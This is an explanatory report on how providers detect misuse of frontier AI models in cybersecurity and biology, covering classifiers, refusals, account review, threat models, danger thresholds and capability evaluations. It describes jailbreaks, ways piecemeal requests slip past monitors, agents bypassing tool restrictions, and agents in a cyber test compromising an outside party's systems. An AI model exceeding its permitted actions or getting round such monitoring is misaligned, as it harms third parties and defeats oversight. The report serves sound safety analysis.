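# Detecting misuse of frontier AI models after release, in cybersecurity and biology

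## How a released model is watched for misuse

Misuse detection means identifying and stopping people who use a released AI model with intent to harm or in ways that break the provider's rules. The most capable models, known as frontier models, cause the most concern in cybersecurity, where they might help someone break into computer systems, and in biology, where they might help someone work towards a weapon. Providers monitor use mainly on hosted services, where the model runs on their own machines and every request passes through them. When someone downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, the developer cannot see how they use it.

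Developers also test their models before release, but those tests cannot fully show how a model will behave in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Developers also cannot simply leave out dangerous knowledge, because much of it is dual use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of data on pathogens, which lets a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Removing all such material would make the model much less useful for medicine, science and security work, so most of it stays in and the provider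 monitors how people use the model.

A model can also do harm that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents running a cybersecurity test that year compromised an outside party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now runs separate monitors for unauthorised action by its models and for misuse by its users. This section covers only misuse.

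### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to look for weaknesses in server software and write code proving that one of them is real. A company's security team might ask for this, and so might someone planning a break-in. Providers can't tell the two apart from the wording alone, which is a large part of why they use several layers of monitoring.

| Step | Who or what acts | When | What is in view |
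|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider's access checks | Before the request | Identity, earlier flags, any special access |
| Check on the request | Automated filters | While the user waits | The message and its conversation |
| Refusal | The model itself | As it answers | The conversation |
| Check on the reply | Automated filters | As the text appears | The reply so far, sometimes the model's internal state |
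| Log | The provider's storage | After the exchange | Prompts and replies, if the provider keeps them |
| Account review | Slower automated systems | Later, with nobody waiting | Patterns across conversations |
| Investigation | Human reviewers and subject experts | Later still | The accounts that the automated systems flagged |
| Enforcement | The provider, rarely the police | After review | The record of the account |

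Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the user's account. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with its current flagship model, describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use security requests that it would ordinarily accept. Vetted users get fewer refusals in return for identity checks and monitoring.

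Misuse is harder to trace to an individual when the account belongs to a business that serves its own customers through the API, the interface by which other companies' software calls the model. OpenAI lets such a business attach a "safety identifier" to its traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one end user without affecting the others. The identifier is optional, and without it the provider may see thousands of people as a single large customer.

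The request then goes to a classifier, a separate model that scores a request, a reply or a whole exchange for a defined kind of content. OpenAI's first classifier determines only whether the conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. It would very likely flag the request about server software, and it might also flag a student's homework on network security. Flagged conversations go to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The slower model therefore checks only the small part of the traffic that might need it.

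Any filter of this kind will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A provider can usually raise recall by setting the filter to react to weaker signs, but the filter then flags more harmless work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives figures for an earlier version of the reasoning monitor, on a test set that the company built to be hard. Recall was 0.838, so the monitor missed about 16 of every 100 exchanges it should have caught. Instead of a false-positive rate, OpenAI gave precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision was 0.647, so about 35 of every 100 flags were mistaken. Calculating the false-positive rate would also require knowing how many harmless cases the test set held. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritized high recall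 and accepted that the filter would sometimes block safe uses.

The model itself is a layer of protection, because developers train it to decline certain requests. In biology, OpenAI keeps this training separate from the training of its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its safeguards to allow what they are meant to refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions without being redesigned for each. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is most concerned about those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain.

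OpenAI tested refusal training alone by running a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks with the surrounding filters switched off. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Some of that gap comes from the design of the test. The automated attackers that produced the prompts were instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to look weak on it.

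If the model begins to answer, the checks continue while it writes. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs small classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful text may be coming, the reply pauses on the user's screen and a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. The safety reasoner sorts replies into threat categories and blocks the high-risk ones.

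The user in the example would probably not get the proof-of-concept exploit they want. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the test tasks that called for this kind of demonstration code. OpenAI measured 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders. The standard safeguards restrict a legitimate security team without vetted access as much as they restrict an intruder.

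### Blocking now, reviewing later

Real-time filters run while a user waits for an answer, so they must be fast and use little enough computing power to run on heavy traffic. Offline monitors, which review exchanges afterwards, don't face that time pressure. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its offline monitors perform better than its real-time ones for this reason, but don't let it intervene right away. By the time an offline monitor flags an exchange, the user already has the reply, though the provider can still prevent the next one.

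Review also depends on stored logs. These let developers find patterns that the real-time filters missed, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and they show where a classifier has blind spots. Logs also contain private conversations and companies' confidential work, so some customers buy zero data retention, a service under which the provider does not keep their prompts and replies. The real-time filters can still run on that traffic, but anyone investigating it later has much less evidence. OpenAI has already had a mild form of this problem with its monitor for unauthorised model behaviour. Because of its retention commitments, it cannot always explain to a customer in detail why the system stopped a conversation.

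For the gravest kinds of misuse, later review may matter more than any single block. In its analysis of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI judged that someone pursuing a biological weapon would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. Anthropic's experts also expected most of the danger to come from long processes with repeated interactions. In cybersecurity, a user can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful while spreading them across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI therefore looks for repetition, such as renewed attempts to chain exploits together or to get usable biological help that its policy forbids. An account that reaches a set threshold may receive deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review.

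Human reviewers can be better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and a provider cannot easily hire enough of them to keep up with its traffic. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's reviewers worked with experts on biological threats. Before launch, the company recruited specialists to attack the safeguards and tested the review process by sending two days of their traffic through its enforcement pipeline. OpenAI reports that every tester active in those two days landed in the high-risk queue, and that staff then banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the parts of the pipeline work together, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a patient user who asks for little at a time, because the testers were trying to extract as much dangerous material as they could.

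OpenAI's response to an account depends on how serious the case looks. The mildest responses are extra monitoring or stricter blocking, and OpenAI may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access. In more serious cases, it may remove access to advanced biological or cyber capabilities, suspend the account or ban it. Because a banned user can open a new account, OpenAI also has measures against repeat offenders. In extreme cases it may notify law enforcement. The company concedes that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool" where the same work can be defensive or criminal.

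Investigators also look beyond the provider's own traffic. Anthropic works with threat intelligence firms that monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When one turns up, the company aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, for instance by training a classifier on many model-written variants of the attack. Until then, the jailbreak may still work for anyone who has it.

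### When developers switched the safeguards on

Much of this monitoring is recent. Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under baseline protections, which included training them to refuse to help with the most dangerous weapons. That month it released Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers, as part of a stricter tier of its safety policy, AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic could no longer rule out from its tests that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the company did not aim to stop people from obtaining single, commonly available facts. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the Opus 4 family was still the only one with this protection in September 2025, although a safeguards team watched for misuse on all the company's models.

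OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. It treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level it defines by meaningful help to novices. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the company's first product at that level. OpenAI also called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence of such help. Its filters covered all of the agent's traffic from the start.

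OpenAI extended its "High" treatment to cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) identifies that coding model as the company's first launch to be treated this way in the field. OpenAI was again taking precautions, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company as lacking "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The safeguards it announced were safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access for advanced capabilities, and enforcement backed by threat intelligence.

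On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. This time the designation was based on a finding that Astra, working without expert guidance, had discovered previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, stresses stronger protections against both misuse and unauthorised action. The company at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

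OpenAI claimed that if ChatGPT agent gave harmful help despite every block, the company would detect the misuse and respond before severe harm followed. Anthropic believes that its measures withstand persistent attempts to misuse Claude for such weapons. Providers will find these claims hard to check themselves, because they have records of what they blocked but may have nothing they would recognise as a sign of what they missed. A provider can count the people it banned, but not everyone who misused its model. Rao and colleagues found that validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release are only beginning to appear, and that the field does not yet have a settled vocabulary.

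## Who might misuse a model, and at which step it would help them

Before training a classifier, providers use a threat model to decide what it should catch. A threat model describes who might do harm, the steps they would take, and where an AI model would help them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among its member companies, explains how to build one for cyberattacks. Analysts start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, then write a detailed scenario that names the attacker, the weakness exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

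An attack has several stages, and an attacker who can't complete one of them can't finish. Analysts therefore look for the bottleneck, the stage that stops a given attacker, and ask whether the model would get them past it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that helps write emails provides very little uplift to a scammer who is fluent in the victim's language, but it may provide a lot to one who can't write in that language.

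A threat model describes how people could misuse an AI model, but it isn't evidence that anyone is doing so. It relies on guesses about attackers' skills and resources, and if it is built around the wrong bottleneck, the provider will watch the wrong requests. The Forum asks companies to state their assumptions openly and revise them as incident reports come in, because attackers keep trying uses that nobody predicted.

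### A break-in, stage by stage

Someone who wants to steal data from a company's network first gathers information about the target. They then look for a way in, such as a flaw in the company's software or an employee they can deceive. Once inside, they gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine until they reach the data, then copy it out. Analysts can use security specialists' standard catalogues of these stages, such as MITRE ATT&CK.

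A novice attacker probably gets stuck trying to break into a system. Descriptions of known flaws are often public, but it takes skill to turn one into code that works against that particular system, and more skill to see why the code fails. A model that writes and debugs code could get a novice past this step.

A skilled criminal can already do all of this, but only against a limited number of targets, because a person has to carry out each intrusion. The Forum points out that a fully automated system could run continuously against many targets at once. Such a system could let the criminal do far more damage, even if they learned nothing new from it.

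A state team has staff and money, so it is more likely to run short of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A model that finds zero-days would therefore help even the best-equipped attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's danger levels, ranks attacks built on new zero-days among the most serious because they are scarce and unpredictable.

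These people would also leave different traces on a provider's platform. A novice might send a long run of basic questions and failed attempts, and a criminal might generate a lot of traffic. A state team could send a few expert requests that look like ordinary security research, and those would be the hardest to notice.

Companies have focused on novices. The Forum found that their safety frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. It also treats how to count uplift as an open question. If a model made ten thousand novices each slightly more capable, together they might overwhelm defenders, even if no single novice became dangerous.

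### A biological threat, stage by stage

For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces a path from information gathering and biological design to procurement, synthesis, testing, scale-up and release. A person can do the first two stages at a computer, but the later ones need materials, equipment and practical skill.

A lone actor with little training would probably stall in the laboratory. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. They also cite an analysis arguing that the tacit barrier is overstated. This question matters because the difficulty of laboratory work is the main reason to think that a novice with a helpful model would still fail.

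An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so it is more likely to be able to use better information. Safeguards on the model are less effective against an insider at a laboratory, who has already passed the checks on identity and authorisation. State programmes are already highly capable, and Chan and colleagues expect them to gain less in relative terms. But even a modest improvement could matter more for a state programme, since it has the specialists and infrastructure to exploit it.

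A provider would see only part of such a project. It cannot observe the laboratory work, but it may receive the questions someone asks when an experiment fails, which is a reason to pay more attention to troubleshooting than to textbook facts. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what their customers request, though the provider does not control this check. Chan and colleagues regard this step as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

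### How the two fields differ

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate use | Very common: programmers and security staff do dual-use work every day | Common for general biology, much rarer for work on dangerous pathogens |
| Intent in the text | Often invisible, since a test and an attack can need the same code | Also hard to read, but few harmless projects need the most dangerous content |
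| Speed | Code may work within minutes of the model's reply | Physical work takes weeks or months |
| Reversibility | Owners can fix flaws and restore many systems, though stolen data stays stolen | Nobody can recall an outbreak |
| What the model can't supply | A target within reach, and sometimes inside access | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials |

The difference in speed affects which kind of monitoring is useful. Someone pursuing a biological weapon would have to keep coming back to the model, so a reviewer who reads the logs a week later may still be in time. In a cyberattack, the model's reply can be the working weapon, and a review the next day may only show where that weapon came from. Cyber monitoring therefore depends more on stopping the reply before it reaches the user. Cybersecurity is also the field where a mistaken block is most likely to affect someone doing legitimate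 work.

Both fields meet OpenAI's test for close tracking. OpenAI requires a plausible causal path to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The relevant ability must also be measurable. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it the same way with 2021 tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most everyday cybercrime falls far below this threshold. OpenAI's safeguards also cover lesser harms, but its danger levels concern catastrophes.

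### From a threat model to a danger level

A company turns a threat model into a rule by setting in advance the threshold at which extra safeguards apply. Most companies define this threshold by what the model can do or help someone do. OpenAI has two such capability levels in each field. A company could instead base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on a direct estimate of risk, which would be more relevant but very hard to do reliably.

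| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

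These definitions cover the same actors as the threat model. In biology, High covers novices and known threats, while Critical covers experts and new threats, or machines that take over the laboratory work. OpenAI's cyber levels describe how much of an attack the model can do alone, without mentioning the user's skill. This fits a field where the model can carry out many of the stages itself.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. OpenAI can act before a model reaches that level, and in June 2025 it set out stronger biological safeguards while its models were still approaching High. At Critical, the 2025 framework also requires safeguards during development. It commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones, which it had not yet done when it wrote the rule. In August 2026, with Astra close to the cyber threshold, the company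 said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Other companies set different thresholds. According to the Forum's February 2026 comparison, Amazon considers whether a moderately skilled person could, with a model's help, discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Anthropic's cyber threshold concerns sophisticated destructive attacks. Meta describes outcomes instead of abilities, and it includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which is not mentioned in the other companies' cyber thresholds. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's.

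Companies also use different baselines. Amazon counts only help beyond what other public tools and research offer, so its threshold becomes harder to reach whenever someone releases a capable open-weight model, whereas OpenAI always compares with 2021. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" uplift and a "hardened" target have no agreed meaning, so companies have to use judgement when deciding whether costly safeguards apply. Setting a threshold in advance is still better than deciding after the test results are in, because outsiders can compare what the company does with what it said it would do.

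### Can a filter tell good intent from bad?

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the provider has to decide which requests to stop. There is a serious argument that filters cannot do this well for dual-use work:

1. The knowledge that lets an attacker exploit a flaw also lets a defender find and fix it.
2. A filter works on the conversation and perhaps on the model's internal activations. The user's real purpose need not show up in either, and a dishonest user can claim any purpose.
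3. If an attacker and a defender send the same request, the filter has to treat them alike.
4. Blocking the request takes a useful tool from the defender, and allowing it gives the same tool to the attacker.

Therefore, no filter can stop the misuse of dual-use knowledge without also stopping legitimate work. Better training would not help, because the filter's input lacks the information needed to tell a malicious user from a legitimate one.

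Attack and defence overlap, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that "detecting malicious intent in cybersecurity contexts is very difficult". But the provider need not rely on the conversation alone. The Forum recommends looking at who is asking, what kind of target they have in mind, and whether the request concerns a known bottleneck. A request to test a small practice program differs from a request to test the control system of a power station, even if the technique is the same. These clues help against careless attackers, but a careful one can imitate a professional, and the provider would still struggle to tell the two apart.

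A filter doesn't need to determine a user's intent if it blocks nearly everyone from a narrow set of content, chosen for the harm it could do if misused. Developers can use the threat model to choose content that would get a dangerous person past a step where they would otherwise be stuck, and that few other people need. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Astra. It requires its safeguards to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

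In biology this reply is fairly convincing. A student, a doctor or a vaccine researcher can do almost all of their work without the content that matters most for a weapon, and the few who do need it often belong to institutions that a provider can check. In cybersecurity it is less convincing, because defenders often use a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. In practice, the limits also affect more work than they formally cover. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

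The narrow set also leaves room for the piecemeal requests that account reviews are meant to catch, since each piece can fall outside it.

### What to block, reserve and leave open

A provider can sort content into material it blocks for everyone, material it reserves for vetted users, and material it leaves open. The Forum's cyber report has examples that fit each group. A model should refuse to develop ransomware for anyone. Simulating an attack on a water treatment plant is useful to the people who protect such plants, so a provider can offer it to vetted partners. Explanations of how common attacks work and how to prevent them can stay open to all.

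Most of the difficult cyber cases fall into the reserved group, because the most dangerous abilities are also valuable to defenders. In biology, a provider can block more requests outright. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives examples of requests that models should learn to refuse, such as those for help with building bioweapons, acquiring dangerous pathogens or getting around biosecurity protocols. Ordinary biology stays open, but for some pathogen research the Forum suggests limiting certain queries to verified researchers or institutions.

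A filter is only one way to enforce these rules. In both its biology taxonomy and its cyber report, the Forum sorts safeguards by what they do:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model or tries to remove it afterwards.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse or to give a safer answer.
- Detection and intervention covers classifiers and the monitoring of accounts.
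- Access control determines who can use which abilities.
- Ecosystem measures strengthen defences elsewhere, for example by sharing information about threats.

The biology taxonomy also records how established each safeguard was in July 2025. All the member companies' frameworks mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and replies, but only some mentioned monitoring for patterns of abuse over time. The Forum still classed identity verification and access based on a user's credentials as experimental or proposed. This is a problem if the dual-use argument is right, because filters lack information about who the user is. By February 2026 some developers were piloting trusted access for cyber defenders, but the Forum warned that people can fake credentials and that manual vetting is hard to scale.

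Each safeguard can also harm legitimate users. The Forum notes that biological filters may block many legitimate scientific queries. One proposed alternative is to slow down suspicious users or secretly give them useless answers, so that they do not realise they have been detected. If the detector is wrong, a scientist may build on a false answer without learning that the error was deliberate. An open refusal is frustrating, but the scientist at least knows to look elsewhere.

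Other developers don't have to adopt any of these safeguards. If one of them releases an equally capable model without protections, anyone willing to switch to it can avoid the careful provider's filters. The Forum gives this as a reason to invest in measures outside the model, which work whichever model a person used.

### When an agent operates the biological tools

The threat model for biology has become more complicated since the Forum wrote its taxonomy. Scientists increasingly use specialised AI tools that work on proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Until recently, users had to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results, which limited who could use these tools. An AI agent, a model that can plan a task and operate other software, may now do much of this work for them.

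The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) identifies two dangers in combining agents with these tools. Agents could let non-experts do things that once required years of training, which would make the design stage less of a bottleneck. They could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts design and optimise things that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents could already perform initial steps in choosing and operating several biological tools, but its claim about experts rests mainly on conversations with specialists about what might become possible. Laboratory work would still be needed in either case, unless the agent could also direct a laboratory.

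Safeguards inside the specialised tools offer limited protection. Chan and colleagues explain that models of genes and proteins do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse a request as a chatbot can. Developers can restrict a tool in other ways, but the Forum cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable built-in restrictions. An agent might also reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers and open software. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on the company that runs the agent.

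A provider has to monitor different things when its model acts as an agent. In a chat, the worrying content appears in a question or an answer. An agent's user might type one bland instruction, after which the agent runs programs, retrieves data and passes results from one tool to the next. The Forum advises developers to monitor this activity separately from chat, because the warning signs may be spread over many steps. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review, and it raises the option of giving vetted users with defensive projects access first. A provider can apply these measures to agents on its own service, but it has no comparable view of open-weight agents.

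## What tests before release show, and what they miss

Once developers have settled on the bottlenecks in their threat model, they have to find out whether a particular AI model would get someone past them. Before release, they do this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or help a person do. These include exam questions, simulated computer networks for the model to attack, and experiments in which people attempt a task with or without a model. Exam questions are the cheapest to run and the furthest from real misuse. Experiments with people are much closer to it, but they take months, and developers may have replaced the models before the results come out.

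### Exam questions

OpenAI tested Astra's knowledge of virology with 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

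A score like this can be too low because developers train their models to refuse some of the questions. OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra's ordinary score was 63.33% and its adjusted score was 90%. The warning level was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depends on how one counts the refusals. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the same effect in the organisation's index of biological ability, where some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more.

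When refusals were counted as successes, Astra scored above the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level in biology. It scored below that level on the fourth, which asks the model to fix errors in published laboratory procedures.

OpenAI tests for the Critical level with tasks that stand in for dangerous design work, such as predicting how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, against a warning level of 0.60, and did not cross the warning level in the other three tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that these levels are difficult to set. It chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the comparison is less exact than it looks.

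### Simulated networks

In cybersecurity, testers can have the model attempt the harmful task itself, on computers that nobody depends on. The simplest tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave such puzzles to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

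AISI built cyber ranges because a real break-in requires many steps in the right order, while a puzzle tests one skill. These ranges are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

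A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain a good part of the increase from three to six. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. The earlier version had never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

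AISI's ranges are easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, but cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The results also don't show whether anyone would notice such an attack in time, because the model had no reason to avoid detection.

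### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare the results. The group without a model can usually use the internet, because a real attacker could too.

Anthropic ran written trials of this kind, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

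AISI studied a narrower task, in which non-experts wrote a plan for recreating a virus from scratch. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that people with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* gives this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probability. If 10% of people succeed without a model, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the share to about 34%, or 3.4 times as many. That would still be a large effect, but the task was only to write a plan.

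The largest trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the construction of a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

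The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers and a separate panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) had all expected models to more than double that number.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
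| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

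The rest of the data suggests a smaller benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance, because they designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

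The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virus builders in eight weeks. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides very little evidence about trained biologists. In some ways the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined attacker could continue for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

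Models that outscore virologists on exams gave novices little help in the lab, partly because experts write the exam questions in technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching them.

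The trial also casts some doubt on how much protection tacit knowledge offers. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. An earlier Anthropic pilot, with just eight people and simpler tasks, also found no uplift, and everyone in it did surprisingly well. These results make it harder to interpret a novice's success with AI without a comparison group. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks, but judging how much AI helped would require knowing how similar people did without it.

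### Ability is different from use

Even a perfect test would show only whether a model could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations cannot show whether anyone would use that help to develop a biological weapon.

Test scores are also a poor guide to where misuse will turn up. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the Mythos family, which had done so well on AISI's ranges, and that was illicit distillation (using a model's output to train another model). Stricter safeguards may partly explain this. Still, a company that watched only its highest-scoring models would have missed nearly all of these operations.

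### Why scores can be too low

OpenAI describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". Further training, longer runs or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages) could bring out abilities that the testers didn't see. Users have months to find such improvements after a release.

AISI measured one part of this effect by varying how much computing the model could use, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On the 32-step range, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

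The tests of Astra may show the same thing. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one, in the tests behind the Critical rating. They ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. After 29 hours it broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. The targets differed as well as the set-up, so the set-up may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, someone who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded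 that Astra couldn't break into hardened systems.

### How quickly results go out of date

AISI tracks how long a cyber task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Even at the 4.7-month rate, the best models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months. Hong and colleagues took roughly six months to publish their results after their last laboratory session, which is quick for a trial of that size.

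Abilities also spread to models that nobody monitors. In July 2026, AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before V4-Pro. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

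Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite every time, even under a tight limit on tokens. OpenAI has retired the two evaluations it used for the High level in cybersecurity and is considering retiring two of the biology tests that Astra passed.

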